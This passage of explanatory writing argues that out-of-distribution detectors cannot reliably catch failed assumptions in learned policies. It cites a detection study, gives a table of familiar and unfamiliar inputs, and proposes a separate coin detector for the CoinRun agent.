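Many of these methods look for unfamiliar inputs, which is itself difficult. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector rated a random dog picture as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

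Nor would a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs be a guard, because an input can be familiar when an assumption has failed and unfamiliar when every assumption holds:

| Input | Assumption holds | Assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A coin at the end of an ordinary level | A measurement of 2 after the prior mean moves from 0 to 1 |
| Unfamiliar | A box of a new size that the robot can still close | A measurement of 6 after the prior mean moves from 0 to 5 |

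Moving the coin leaves the input close to the familiar case because it changes only a few pixels, while a new background changes thousands and may not matter to the agent at all. Sometimes the input contains no sign of the failure. When someone needs fourth powers instead of cubes, the cubing program still receives the same number 2, and the commuter's road looks normal on the morning after the firm has moved.

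A guard therefore has to test the particular fact that the policy depends on, often using information from outside the policy. For CoinRun, a designer could add a separate coin detector and call the expert whenever a coin appears anywhere but the end of the level. The network that saw the screen learned something similar, but only because it trained on levels with moved coins. The designer could have used those same levels to train the original agent.
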